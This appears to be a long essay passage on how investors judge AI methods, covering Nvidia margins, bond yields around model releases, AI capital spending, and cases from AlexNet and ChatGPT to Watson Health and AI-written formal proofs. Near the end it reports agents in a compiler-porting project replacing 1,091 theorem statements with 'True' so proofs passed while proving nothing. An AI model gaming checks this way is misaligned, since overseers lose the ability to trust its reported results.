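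Investors who ignored coding tools in 2021 may have made a reasonable judgement on the evidence available. Christiano knew the field well and had put some of his own money into AI companies, yet he still underestimated the market for these tools many times over. His error also shows that a method can be mispriced even when a good judge's estimate of its market is low.

### A forecast about Nvidia's profits

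Christiano's other forecast was about Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for training and running AI models. In 2021 he said that Nvidia sold these chips for about ten times their cost. Yudkowsky asked how it could sustain that markup, which didn't seem to fit Christiano's picture of a world where competitors rush in. Christiano replied that Nvidia hadn't historically sold many chips for AI, so rivals hadn't had much to gain by catching up. He expected Nvidia's lead to disappear, its markup to shrink and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI.

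He had already lost this bet once. Over the previous year he had moved his Nvidia money into other semiconductor companies, which rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He said the loss made him like the bet even more.

Nvidia's gross margin is a rough test. A margin of 75% means Nvidia charges $4 for something that costs it $1. In the year to January 2022, its margin was about 65%, according to its accounts. The later figures come from NVIDIA (2025), Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

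| Period | Gross margin | Price for each $1 of cost | Revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | about 65% | $2.86 | |
| Quarter to October 2024 | 74.6% | $3.94 | $35.1 billion |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% | $3.76 | $57.0 billion |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | $3.97 | $115.8 billion |
| Quarter to January 2027 (company forecast) | 71% to 72% | about $3.50 | about $130 billion |

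Between autumn 2024 and autumn 2026, Nvidia more than tripled its revenue and kept its margin almost unchanged. After five years, the margin shows no sign of the erosion that Christiano expected, except perhaps in the company's forecast for the next quarter. The forecast margin is about three points lower but still higher than in 2021, and the drop could come from more expensive components as easily as from competition.

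These figures don't show whether Nvidia's AI chips carry the tenfold markup, which would be a gross margin of 90%, because they cover everything the company sells. In 2021 it still earned a large part of its revenue from video-game hardware, but data centres now account for about 93%. Some of the rise in its average margin since then may therefore come from selling more of its most profitable products, and the markup on each AI chip could have fallen over the same period.

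Christiano's forecast also had no deadline. He spoke of an eventual move away from Nvidia's type of chip, so he could still be right. But an investor who acted on the forecast in 2021 would by now have waited five years for the margin to fall, and might have lost their clients in the meantime, as Shleifer and Vishny describe.

High margins can survive competition for a while if demand grows faster than supply. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its chips for cloud computing were sold out, and buyers who can't get enough chips from anyone have little bargaining power. Christiano's argument could still hold once supply catches up. But the figures count against the idea that large profits quickly attract enough competition to remove them, since Nvidia's rivals have had years of warning and plenty of money.

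Yudkowsky gets little credit for this result, because he said at the time that he had no forecast of his own. The result does fit his remark about chip manufacturing, which he treated as the standard case of many competitors making steady progress. Even there, he said, TSMC had an advantage that its rivals didn't share, as Intel had before it. But Nvidia's margins are weak evidence of how sudden progress in AI will be, because a company can stay ahead for years without a sudden advance in technology.

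Nvidia's margins don't show that other investors have neglected AI chips. Nvidia publishes those margins every quarter, so everyone can see the profit, and Google has designed its own AI chips for years. The difficulty is in making a chip and software that customers will accept as a replacement for Nvidia's. Someone who finds a similar profit elsewhere should ask how many people have already tried to compete for it, and what stopped them.

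## What investment and asset prices can show

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on how large investors expect those profits to be and when. An AI company's profit is the portion of its product's benefit that the company captures. Investors discount later profits at the yearly return they require for waiting and taking risks. At 10%, a profit of $110 million in a year is worth $100 million today.

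At that rate, all four of these companies are worth $100 million, if each makes a single profit and then closes:

| Benefit created | Captured share | Profit | When the profit arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $220 million | 50% | $110 million | in 1 year |
| $2.2 billion | 5% | $110 million | in 1 year |
| $519 million | 50% | $259 million | in 10 years |
| $13.5 billion | 5% | $673 million | in 20 years |

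Someone who sees only the price can't tell a modest product that will pay next year from a huge one that will pay in 20 years. Anthropic's value of about $2 trillion in November 2026 shows that investors expect it to grow a great deal, but not when. At a discount rate of 10%, that price fits a profit of $200 billion a year forever, starting in a year. It also fits ten years of no profit, followed by about $519 billion a year forever.

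Comparing companies can help a little to show how much of their value comes from the chance of building transformative AI. The forum post *Finance and AI Timelines* compared three in spring 2025, when OpenAI was worth $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only planned product is superintelligence, $32 billion. The post suggested that all three had a similar chance of building AI that would transform the world. If so, that chance accounted for at most $32 billion of OpenAI's value, or about 12%, and the rest came from the prospect of an ordinary consumer business. But nobody could check whether the chances were similar. Anthropic's value has since risen more than thirtyfold, which could reflect its sales of coding tools, better odds of building superintelligence, or both.

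More advanced AI could even lower some AI companies' share prices. The same post argued that Nvidia would be worthless if AI could design chips as well as Nvidia's engineers can.

### What long-term interest rates should do

Government bonds are easier to interpret, because a bond pays a fixed amount on a fixed date and nobody has to guess who will capture the gain. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used bonds to infer when investors expect *transformative AI*. They defined this as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or drives humanity extinct. Their argument has four steps:

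1. People who expect to be much richer later will value an extra dollar less then than they do now, so they save less and borrow more.
2. People who expect to die before they can spend their savings also save less.
3. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, the *real interest rate*, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation, goes up.
4. So if investors expected either outcome within 30 years, 30-year real rates would be very high today.

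In the January 2023 forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or financial markets were badly wrong about it.

The simplest version of the theory is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. *ρ* measures their impatience, including any risk that they won't live to spend the money. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

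That calculation assumes that everyone is certain about future growth. Suppose instead that investors see some chance of growth jumping to 30% now and staying there for ten years, and otherwise expect 1%. With the same *ρ* and *σ*, the ten-year real rate would be:

| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 31% |

A 10% chance adds only one percentage point to interest rates, because in the other 90% of cases people need the bond's payment as much as ever. A 10% chance of extinction within the ten years would add about the same. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI soon, but weak evidence that they put the chance below 10%.

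The argument also depends on growth and real rates moving together in practice. Earlier studies mostly estimated expected inflation from past inflation, but such estimates can be badly wrong when inflation is changing fast. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation and professional forecasts from 89 countries. They found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

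The long-run evidence is thin because the United States first issued inflation-linked bonds in 1997, which leaves time for only one full 20-year period. All of the data also come from periods of ordinary growth, so nobody has observed how 30% growth would affect interest rates.

The 30-year real rate was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range, and far below what a confident forecast of transformative AI would produce. He added that even 5% growth, which would be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates. Long-term rates had risen by about 3.5 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. AI companies' borrowing to build data centres had probably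 pushed rates up too.

### Why low rates could be misleading

Bond buyers care about their own future incomes, which may not rise when national income does. Suppose AI doubles national income within ten years, but a teacher who saves in bonds expects her pay to fall from $60,000 to $40,000. She has a reason to save more. If most bond buyers also expect to earn less, interest rates will fall while the economy booms.

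The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which AI's gains are unequal in this way. In his main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If he is right, low rates are weak evidence of expected growth, but they would still be evidence against a widespread expectation of extinction, which would give both rich and poor less reason to save.

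Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what people expect to be able to buy. People who expect to have more of what they already buy may see little point in saving, but someone who expects a new treatment that adds 20 healthy years has a good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if new goods keep money valuable to people however rich they become, even very fast growth might not raise interest rates.

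Uncertainty also holds interest rates down, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models an economy in which AI raises average long-term growth to about 7% a year. In the model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because that growth is far from certain.

Finally, the market could be wrong. Suppose an investor is sure that the 30-year real rate will rise from 2.75% to 5.75% once other investors take AI seriously. She sells short an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. If the rate rises soon, the bond loses 58% of its value and she makes a large profit, even if transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. But if the rate first falls by one percentage point, the bond's price rises by 34%, and she may have to close the bet at a loss, like the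 funds that Shleifer and Vishny described.

In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin agrees that mispricing lasts longer when a bet takes longer to pay off. For example, four years before a US presidential election, prediction market prices can imply that absurd candidates have a real chance of winning, because few people want to tie up their money for that long to bet against them.

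Some investors trade on their beliefs about AI. Halperin says Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund reportedly manages $1.5 billion, expects interest rates to rise as bond traders start to take AI into account. But the market for US government debt is worth tens of trillions of dollars, so a fund of that size can't correct mispriced rates by itself. If rates are wrong, many large investors must also be wrong about them, or unable to wait for them to correct.

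### Bond yields around model releases

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about AI should move the prices of long-term bonds. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until it pays out, so yields fall when prices rise. The simple theory predicts that yields rise on news of faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, looked at US government bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields instead fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average between 15 trading days before a release and 15 trading days after it.

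Yields moved no more than usual around these dates, but they fell more consistently. This surprised the two economists, who had expected larger movements without a consistent direction.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) extends an earlier study and covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years by about 1%.

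To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. Using 15 trading days on either side of each date, and allowing for the number of bonds tested, they got a result as extreme as the real one from about 4% of the random sets. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

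They then used forecasts from the website Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases with good news, and randomly chosen dates would show a fall that large less than 1% of the time. They found no significant change in yields around the other 13.

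The result holds after dropping any one release date, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. The date on which OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude needs particular care because it fell four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the typical release. Some outsiders get early access to models, but we can't tell whether bond traders learned anything from them. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, responded clearly, which is a little odd if the releases contained important news about AI.

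Suppose the effect is real. In a simple model where everyone shares the economy's gains, each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of risk. It is hard to believe that a series of better AI models made investors that much gloomier about growth. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers may seem surprisingly large, and discuss other explanations:

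- **Unequal gains.** As in Maresca's model, the people who buy safe bonds may expect AI to make them poorer, so they save more.
- **More saving by the rich.** The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI raises the wealth of people who save a large part of any gain. Their extra saving would lower rates even if everyone expected to be better off.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would help the US government repay what it owes. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

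A related study by Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This would fit the first explanation if investors expect a few owners to keep the gains from closed models and many people to share the gains from open ones. But this is a guess that none of the studies can test directly.

None of these explanations clearly accounts for why yields didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been very bad. Around the 13 disappointing releases, Metaculus users on average still became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

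If the effect is real, bond investors were already responding to AI news, so it would be hard to argue that they had overlooked AI as a whole. We couldn't infer from the effect whether any particular AI method makes money.

### Why shares can fall before a technology spreads

Share prices can fall because investors understand a new technology well. American share prices collapsed in 1973 and 1974, soon after the first microprocessors went on sale, and stayed low relative to the size of the economy for about a decade. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (1999), by Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic, argues that investors foresaw the damage that information technology would do to established companies. The companies that would profit from it hadn't yet sold shares to the public, and many didn't exist yet.

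Suppose the companies on the stock market earn $80 billion a year and investors expect this to last forever. At a discount rate of 8%, the companies are worth $1 trillion. Investors then learn that in ten years newcomers with a new technology will take half of these profits and earn another $80 billion a year from new products. The established companies immediately lose 23% of their value. The newcomers' future profits are worth about $695 billion today, so the technology has made companies as a whole more valuable. The stock market still falls, because nobody can buy the newcomers' shares yet.

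Oil prices and inflation also rose sharply in those years, which could also explain the timing. But Greenwood and Jovanovic's account has the advantage of explaining why newer companies contributed so much to the market's later recovery.

Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi explained a different pattern, a boom followed by a crash, in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). While few companies use a technology, its failure would do little harm to the wider economy, so an investor with many different shares can accept that risk. Once most of the economy depends on the technology, its failure could cause a recession. Investors can least afford to lose money in a recession, so they demand a higher return.

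Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $5 a share next year, and the payment will then grow by 4% a year. If investors require a 9% return, the share is worth $5 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04), or $100. The technology then succeeds and spreads, so investors expect $6 next year instead, but they now require a 12% return. The share is worth $6 ÷ (0.12 − 0.04), or $75. Its price has fallen by a quarter even though investors expect higher payments.

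Before that point, prices may have risen for years as investors learned that the technology was better than they had thought. Investors couldn't have predicted the crash, because they didn't know the technology would spread, though the episode looks like a bubble in hindsight. Pastor and Veronesi found support for their model in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares between 1992 and 2005.

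The model doesn't show that the prices of 1999 were sensible, because over-optimistic investors would also produce a boom and a crash. But it does mean that a crash in AI shares wouldn't be enough to show that AI had been overrated or that investors had been irrational.

### What the spending on AI shows

Investment shows what companies are willing to risk. Wachter and Wachter added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most spending on AI data centres. Their figures date from June 2026.

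| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1.09 trillion | 3.4% |

By comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and some of the spending is outside the United States. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, so the last row is Wachter and Wachter's estimate. The 2026 figure was too low by the end of July. Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion (*Fortune*) and Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE), which brings the total to nearly $800 billion.

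Wachter and Wachter assume that managers wouldn't spend this much unless they expected to get it back. If so, managers must expect the AI sector's productivity to rise to about 2.7 times its current level. AI would then add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total US growth by 2030, depending on whether further advances follow. This is an estimate of what managers believe, and they may be wrong. They may also be spending defensively, because each company fears falling behind the others more than it fears wasting money.

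If the companies' $755 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors require a 10% return, the equipment has to bring in roughly $199 billion a year after running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $105 billion a year by August 2026, before subtracting any costs, according to the figures from You and Bye in the previous section. The spending therefore depends on future growth, though this doesn't prove that the companies are overspending, because the data centres have many other customers and AI revenue is growing quickly.

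Hundreds of billions of dollars are going into data centres, so it would be hard to call the leading approach to AI neglected. The spending could be a good investment, or it could be far too much.

These totals show very little about smaller methods. Suppose a few academics and one start-up are working on an unusual way of training AI, with a combined budget of $5 million a year. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the five companies' spending in 2026, so the budget could grow a hundredfold without noticeably changing the total. Share prices don't help much either, because the method has none of its own, and a large company's shares would hardly move if a small team there made the method work.

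The price investors pay in the start-up's private funding rounds is more informative, but it mostly reflects the opinions of optimists. If 20 funds look at the start-up and 19 think it is worthless, the one that disagrees sets the price, and the other 19 can't lower it because they have no shares to sell short. If all 20 decline, there is no price, and an outsider can't tell why they declined.

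## Testing a claim of neglect on past and present cases

Share prices and spending totals reveal little about a single method. Someone who suspects that investors overlooked one has to reconstruct the decision they faced, in this order:

1. Fix the task and the quality it requires. "Recognising images" is too vague to date or cost, but "reading the amount on a cheque with at most 1% errors" isn't.
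2. Find the first time the method did that task at that quality on real work.
3. Rebuild the full cost at that date, using that year's prices for computing, data and human checking, and put it into the break-even formula.
4. List the complements that were missing, and find out when each became available.
5. Estimate the captured share.
6. Name somebody who could have acted, and work out what a trial would have cost them.

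For a past case, what changed just before the money arrived is also evidence of whether the method was early or neglected. If a cost fell or a new complement appeared, the method was probably early. If somebody demonstrated the method while costs stayed the same, it was probably neglected, because an investor could have paid for that demonstration sooner.

Google's search engine at first lacked a complement it needed to be profitable. Gwern points out that it was one of many search engines and had no good way to make money until about four years after launch, when it copied the advertising auction of a rival, Overture. An investor who turned Google down before then might still have thought its search results were good.

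### Neural networks, from cheques to photographs

In 1996, American banks began using cheque readers built around a *convolutional neural network*, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. A cheque reader was worth buying if it could read half of a bank's cheques with no more than 1% errors and pass the rest to clerks. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reports that this system read 82% of cheques correctly, misread 1% and passed on 17%.

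If a bank processed 2 million cheques a day and paid clerks 5 cents a cheque, a machine that handled 83% of them would save $83,000 a day, before the cost of its errors. Neural networks were therefore already profitable for reading cheques in 1996. Few other tasks involved so many small, similar images.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a much larger network, AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet worked on much the same principle as the cheque reader, but that similarity doesn't by itself show that investors ignored a good method for 16 years.

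Judging by AlexNet's size and the number of pictures it processed, training it took about 470 quadrillion arithmetic operations. These are rough estimates of the hardware that could have done this in a week or two:

| Year | Hardware | Price | Time for one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | ASCI Red, then the world's fastest supercomputer | about $50 million | one to two weeks |
| 2007 | eight GeForce 8800 GTX graphics cards | about $4,800 | about a week |
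| 2012 | two GeForce GTX 580 graphics cards, which AlexNet used | about $1,000 | five to six days |

If the supercomputer lasted five years, a 12-day run would have accounted for about $330,000 of its price, and a new design takes many runs. The 2007 estimate assumes that the work divides perfectly among the cards, which it wouldn't, and it leaves out the cost of the computers that hold them. But even at three times the price, a university could have afforded it.

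By 2007, data was a bigger obstacle than computing. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's research group first presented in 2009. Researchers could get these photographs for free from 2010, but a team in 2007 would have had to label its own. If the team paid five people 1 cent each to check every picture, and only one picture in ten was usable, 1.2 million usable pictures would have cost $600,000.

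Within months of the contest, Google bought the three researchers' new company for $44 million, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021). The graphics cards the researchers had used had been on sale since late 2010, and the photographs had been available for about as long. Costs had hardly changed since then, so the demonstration seems to have attracted the money. By this test, neural networks for photographs were early until about 2010 and neglected for the next two years.

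Even those two years may overstate the neglect. AlexNet relied on *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising the pictures. Hinton's group published dropout only in 2012, so a trial in 2010 might have worked less well.

Hindsight makes the earlier neglect of neural networks look worse than it was. In 2007 a supporter could point to the cheque readers, but rival methods did about as well on the small image collections then in use. By 2011 the evidence was better, because neural networks running on graphics cards had improved speech recognition and won a contest to recognise traffic signs. According to Econlib, people can see that a method improves with more computing only once investment has made computing cheap enough. As in the hardware lottery, sceptics could cite the lack of results when nobody had funded the work needed to produce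 them.

Experts can also be wrong about what is missing. Gwern recounts that in 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported that his colleagues largely agreed hardware was not the chief obstacle to human-level AI. Gwern thinks the hardware of the time fell short by a factor of at least a million. It is therefore safer to estimate what a method would have cost to run at the time than to rely on what experts believed.

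### Language models, from the transformer to ChatGPT

In 2017, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Their largest translation model trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics chips, which would have cost about $1,000 to rent. But five years later, the money came from answering ordinary people's questions and drafting text for them well enough that they came back, rather than from translation.

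OpenAI's GPT-3 came close to being a neglected method in 2020. One outside estimate put its training cost at $4.6 million or more. On the chips that Google rented out in 2017, the same computation would have cost about $16 million, assuming each chip managed 8 trillion operations a second and cost $1.46 an hour. Google could easily have afforded that, but it had little reason then to expect that a model of that size would be so much better. OpenAI did not publish its influential measurements of how language models improve with size until January 2020.

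GPT-3 still often failed to follow instructions. The missing complement was further training based on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI described its version of this training in January 2022. The company employed about 40 contractors for it and used less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 itself had needed. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

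OpenAI made three changes in the year before the money arrived. In January 2022, it made the better-trained models its standard offering. In September, it cut the price of its most capable model from 6 cents to 2 cents per 1,000 tokens. On 30 November, it released a chat version, ChatGPT, on a free website. The first two changes suggest that the method had been early. But the website was cheap to build, and OpenAI had already been selling suitable models for ten months, so the chat product had been neglected, even by OpenAI, for less than a year.

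Putting a language model on a free website wasn't enough to make it popular. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and in November it released Galactica, a language model for scientists. BlenderBot never became popular, and Meta withdrew the public version of Galactica after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. This suggests that the quality of the answers mattered more than free public access.

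Google is the strongest example of a company that could have acted sooner. Its researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives had refused to release it because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of Meena's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought both men back.

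Google had some reason to be cautious. In February 2023, an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. The cost of running a chatbot was also an obstacle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December 2022 that a ChatGPT conversation cost a few cents. If Google had added a 3-cent answer to 3 billion searches a day, it would have spent about $33 billion a year, more than two-fifths of Alphabet's operating profit for 2022.

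A trial would have been much cheaper. If Google had invited 100,000 people and each had ten conversations a day at 3 cents per conversation, it would have spent about $900,000 a month. Google didn't start a small public test of a later chatbot, LaMDA, until August 2022. Running a chatbot for every search was early, but Google probably neglected the option of a trial, which could have taught it a great deal for very little money.

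Investors as a group hadn't neglected language models. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021. When the forum question appeared in the spring of 2022, OpenAI's models could already summarise a paper for anyone who signed up as a developer. Nobody had yet turned that capability into a product for the general public, so the lack of profit was a poor guide to what the models could do.

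### IBM Watson Health

IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM set up its Watson Health division in 2015. IBM spent about $4 billion on companies that held medical data and images. In 2022 it sold most of these assets to an investment firm, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

The procedure's first step cannot be completed for IBM's Watson cancer product. Watson had shown that it could answer quiz questions, most of which have one short, known answer. Its best-known medical product was meant to recommend cancer treatments, and to meet the required quality it had to improve patients' outcomes or save doctors time. IBM never published convincing evidence that it did either, so investors had paid for an unproven capability. The second step therefore has no date to use, and Watson for cancer was neither early nor neglected.

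IBM often cited how frequently Watson agreed with doctors. In one study at an Indian hospital, it agreed with a panel of specialists on 93% of breast cancer cases. But agreement is a poor measure of value, because a hospital gains nothing, except perhaps some confidence, from advice its specialists would have given anyway. The news site STAT reported in 2017 that IBM charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient. At $500, using Watson for 100 patients would cost $50,000 and produce seven disagreements, or about $7,100 for each, and someone would still have to work out who was right in each case.

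The complements were missing too. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project, according to university auditors, and shelved it without using it to treat patients. The hospital switched to a new medical records system during the project, and nobody connected Watson to it. In 2018, STAT reported that doctors had trained the cancer product partly on invented patients, and that IBM's documents contained examples of unsafe recommendations.

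IBM could have tested the product before most of this spending. Three specialists could each have reviewed 500 past cases, comparing Watson's advice with the treatment actually given without knowing which was which. At half an hour per case and $300 an hour for each specialist, this would have cost $225,000. The test couldn't have proved that Watson's advice helped patients live longer, but a bad result could have saved IBM a lot of money.

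Watson's backers mistook a good demonstration for a business. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled why this mistake is easy to make. In his model, as Econlib describes it, an AI system can be excellent at one task and confidently wrong at a similar one. Buyers see only its overall score and don't learn how well it does their own work until they use it.

### The methods nobody remembers

Neural networks and language models are famous because they succeeded, so studying only those two cases would bias someone toward backing unfashionable methods. Judging whether investors should back such methods requires knowing how many similar ones failed, and nobody has a full list.

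Some failures are well known because they were expensive. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which started in 1982, spent more than $300 million on computers designed for logical reasoning, and Gwern calls it a boondoggle. Most failed methods cost very little and disappeared when a student graduated or a start-up closed.

Counting the methods that failed can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 20 methods looked as promising as neural networks did in 2010, and that one would later earn its backer $44 million and the rest nothing. If each trial cost $200,000, an investor could try all 20 for $4 million and make a profit of $40 million. If each trial cost $5 million, trying all 20 would lose $56 million. The winner would earn far more than its own trial cost in either case, so its success can't show whether trying all 20 was the right policy.

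Failure is also weak evidence against an idea, so Gwern advises funders to keep returning to good ideas that have failed. Pets.com collapsed in 2000, but Chewy, another online pet food seller, was worth about $30 billion in 2021.

A fair test of a rule for spotting neglected methods would use only documents from a given year to find every method that met the rule that year. It would then count how many later succeeded and how many failed, including those that vanished.

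### Software with machine-checked proofs

We don't yet know the outcome of a present case, so hindsight can't mislead us. One such case is *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Somebody states the requirements in a formal language, somebody writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known systems for this. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, not just the ones somebody tested.

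Formal verification worked long before it was profitable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years to verify. At $200,000 per person-year, that is $4 million, or about $460 per line. Kleppmann explains that for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of ruling them out, partly because users bear much of the former. The founder of the verification start-up Theorem makes the same point in VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*. His earlier work on verified cryptography took about 15 person-years.

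Language models change this because they can now write the proofs. If a model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. By February 2026, Claude Code had written a correctness proof for one stage of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. According to *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), the researchers guided it in plain English but wrote none of the formal proof themselves.

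Production software followed within months. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, report on SymCrypt, Microsoft's encryption library. Their 237,000 lines of Lean cover 16,700 lines of code, some of it experimental. One early component took them about six months. An agent now needs about a week, plus a few days of human review, to write and verify an additional algorithm. They don't claim a particular productivity gain, because both the tools and the models changed during the project.

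In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified the core encryption code of Signal, a messaging app, in four weeks. The agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). DeepMind put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that both versions were insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the work didn't cover the whole app and that earlier verification by Signal helped. DeepMind did the work for free and hasn't disclosed what it cost.

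These projects had expert teams behind them, and agents still fail at many others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-part programs to write and prove correct. The best agent fully completed 27 and proved nothing on the hardest.

### What a proof costs now

The cost of the proofs themselves has fallen a lot. seL4 required proofs of between 70,000 and 140,000 separate statements. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving them with AI would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, based on an average of $12.60 per statement reported for one proof-writing agent on benchmarks. That is less than half the estimated $4 million for human labour.

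Results from a newer system suggest that the bill could be much lower. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) tested it on 300 statements derived from real programs. It proved 268 for $241 (90 cents each) with GPT-5.6 Terra, and 285 for $116 (41 cents each) with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash. At 90 cents each, seL4's statements would cost between $63,000 and $126,000. But seL4's statements may be harder to prove, and these figures exclude the money spent on failed attempts.

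Inc. Russia reports an even larger saving from a university researcher's tool, which verified the Signal protocol in half a day for under $500. A similar task had taken three people five months. At $200,000 per person-year, their labour would have cost $250,000. The article doesn't say how similar the two tasks were, so the 500 to 1 ratio is at best a rough guide.

Writing correct specifications has become the main difficulty. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 software problems that users had reported. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test still failed on some other input. Given a correct formal specification, the model solved 95% of the problems, up from 85% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they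 covered only part of the required behaviour.

A proof checker can't detect that a theorem states the wrong thing. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes moving a verified compiler from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents. In its first audit, the team found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". The proofs of those statements were valid but showed nothing about the compiler. The team found the problem only because it compared the new statements with the originals, which isn't possible for a program written from scratch.

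Suppose a company wants to verify a 5,000-line program. At seL4's cost per line, it would pay $2.3 million. Now suppose agents can write the proof for $20,000, but two experts need three months each to write and check the specification, at a total cost of $100,000. The company would then pay $120,000, and even free proofs would save it only another $20,000.

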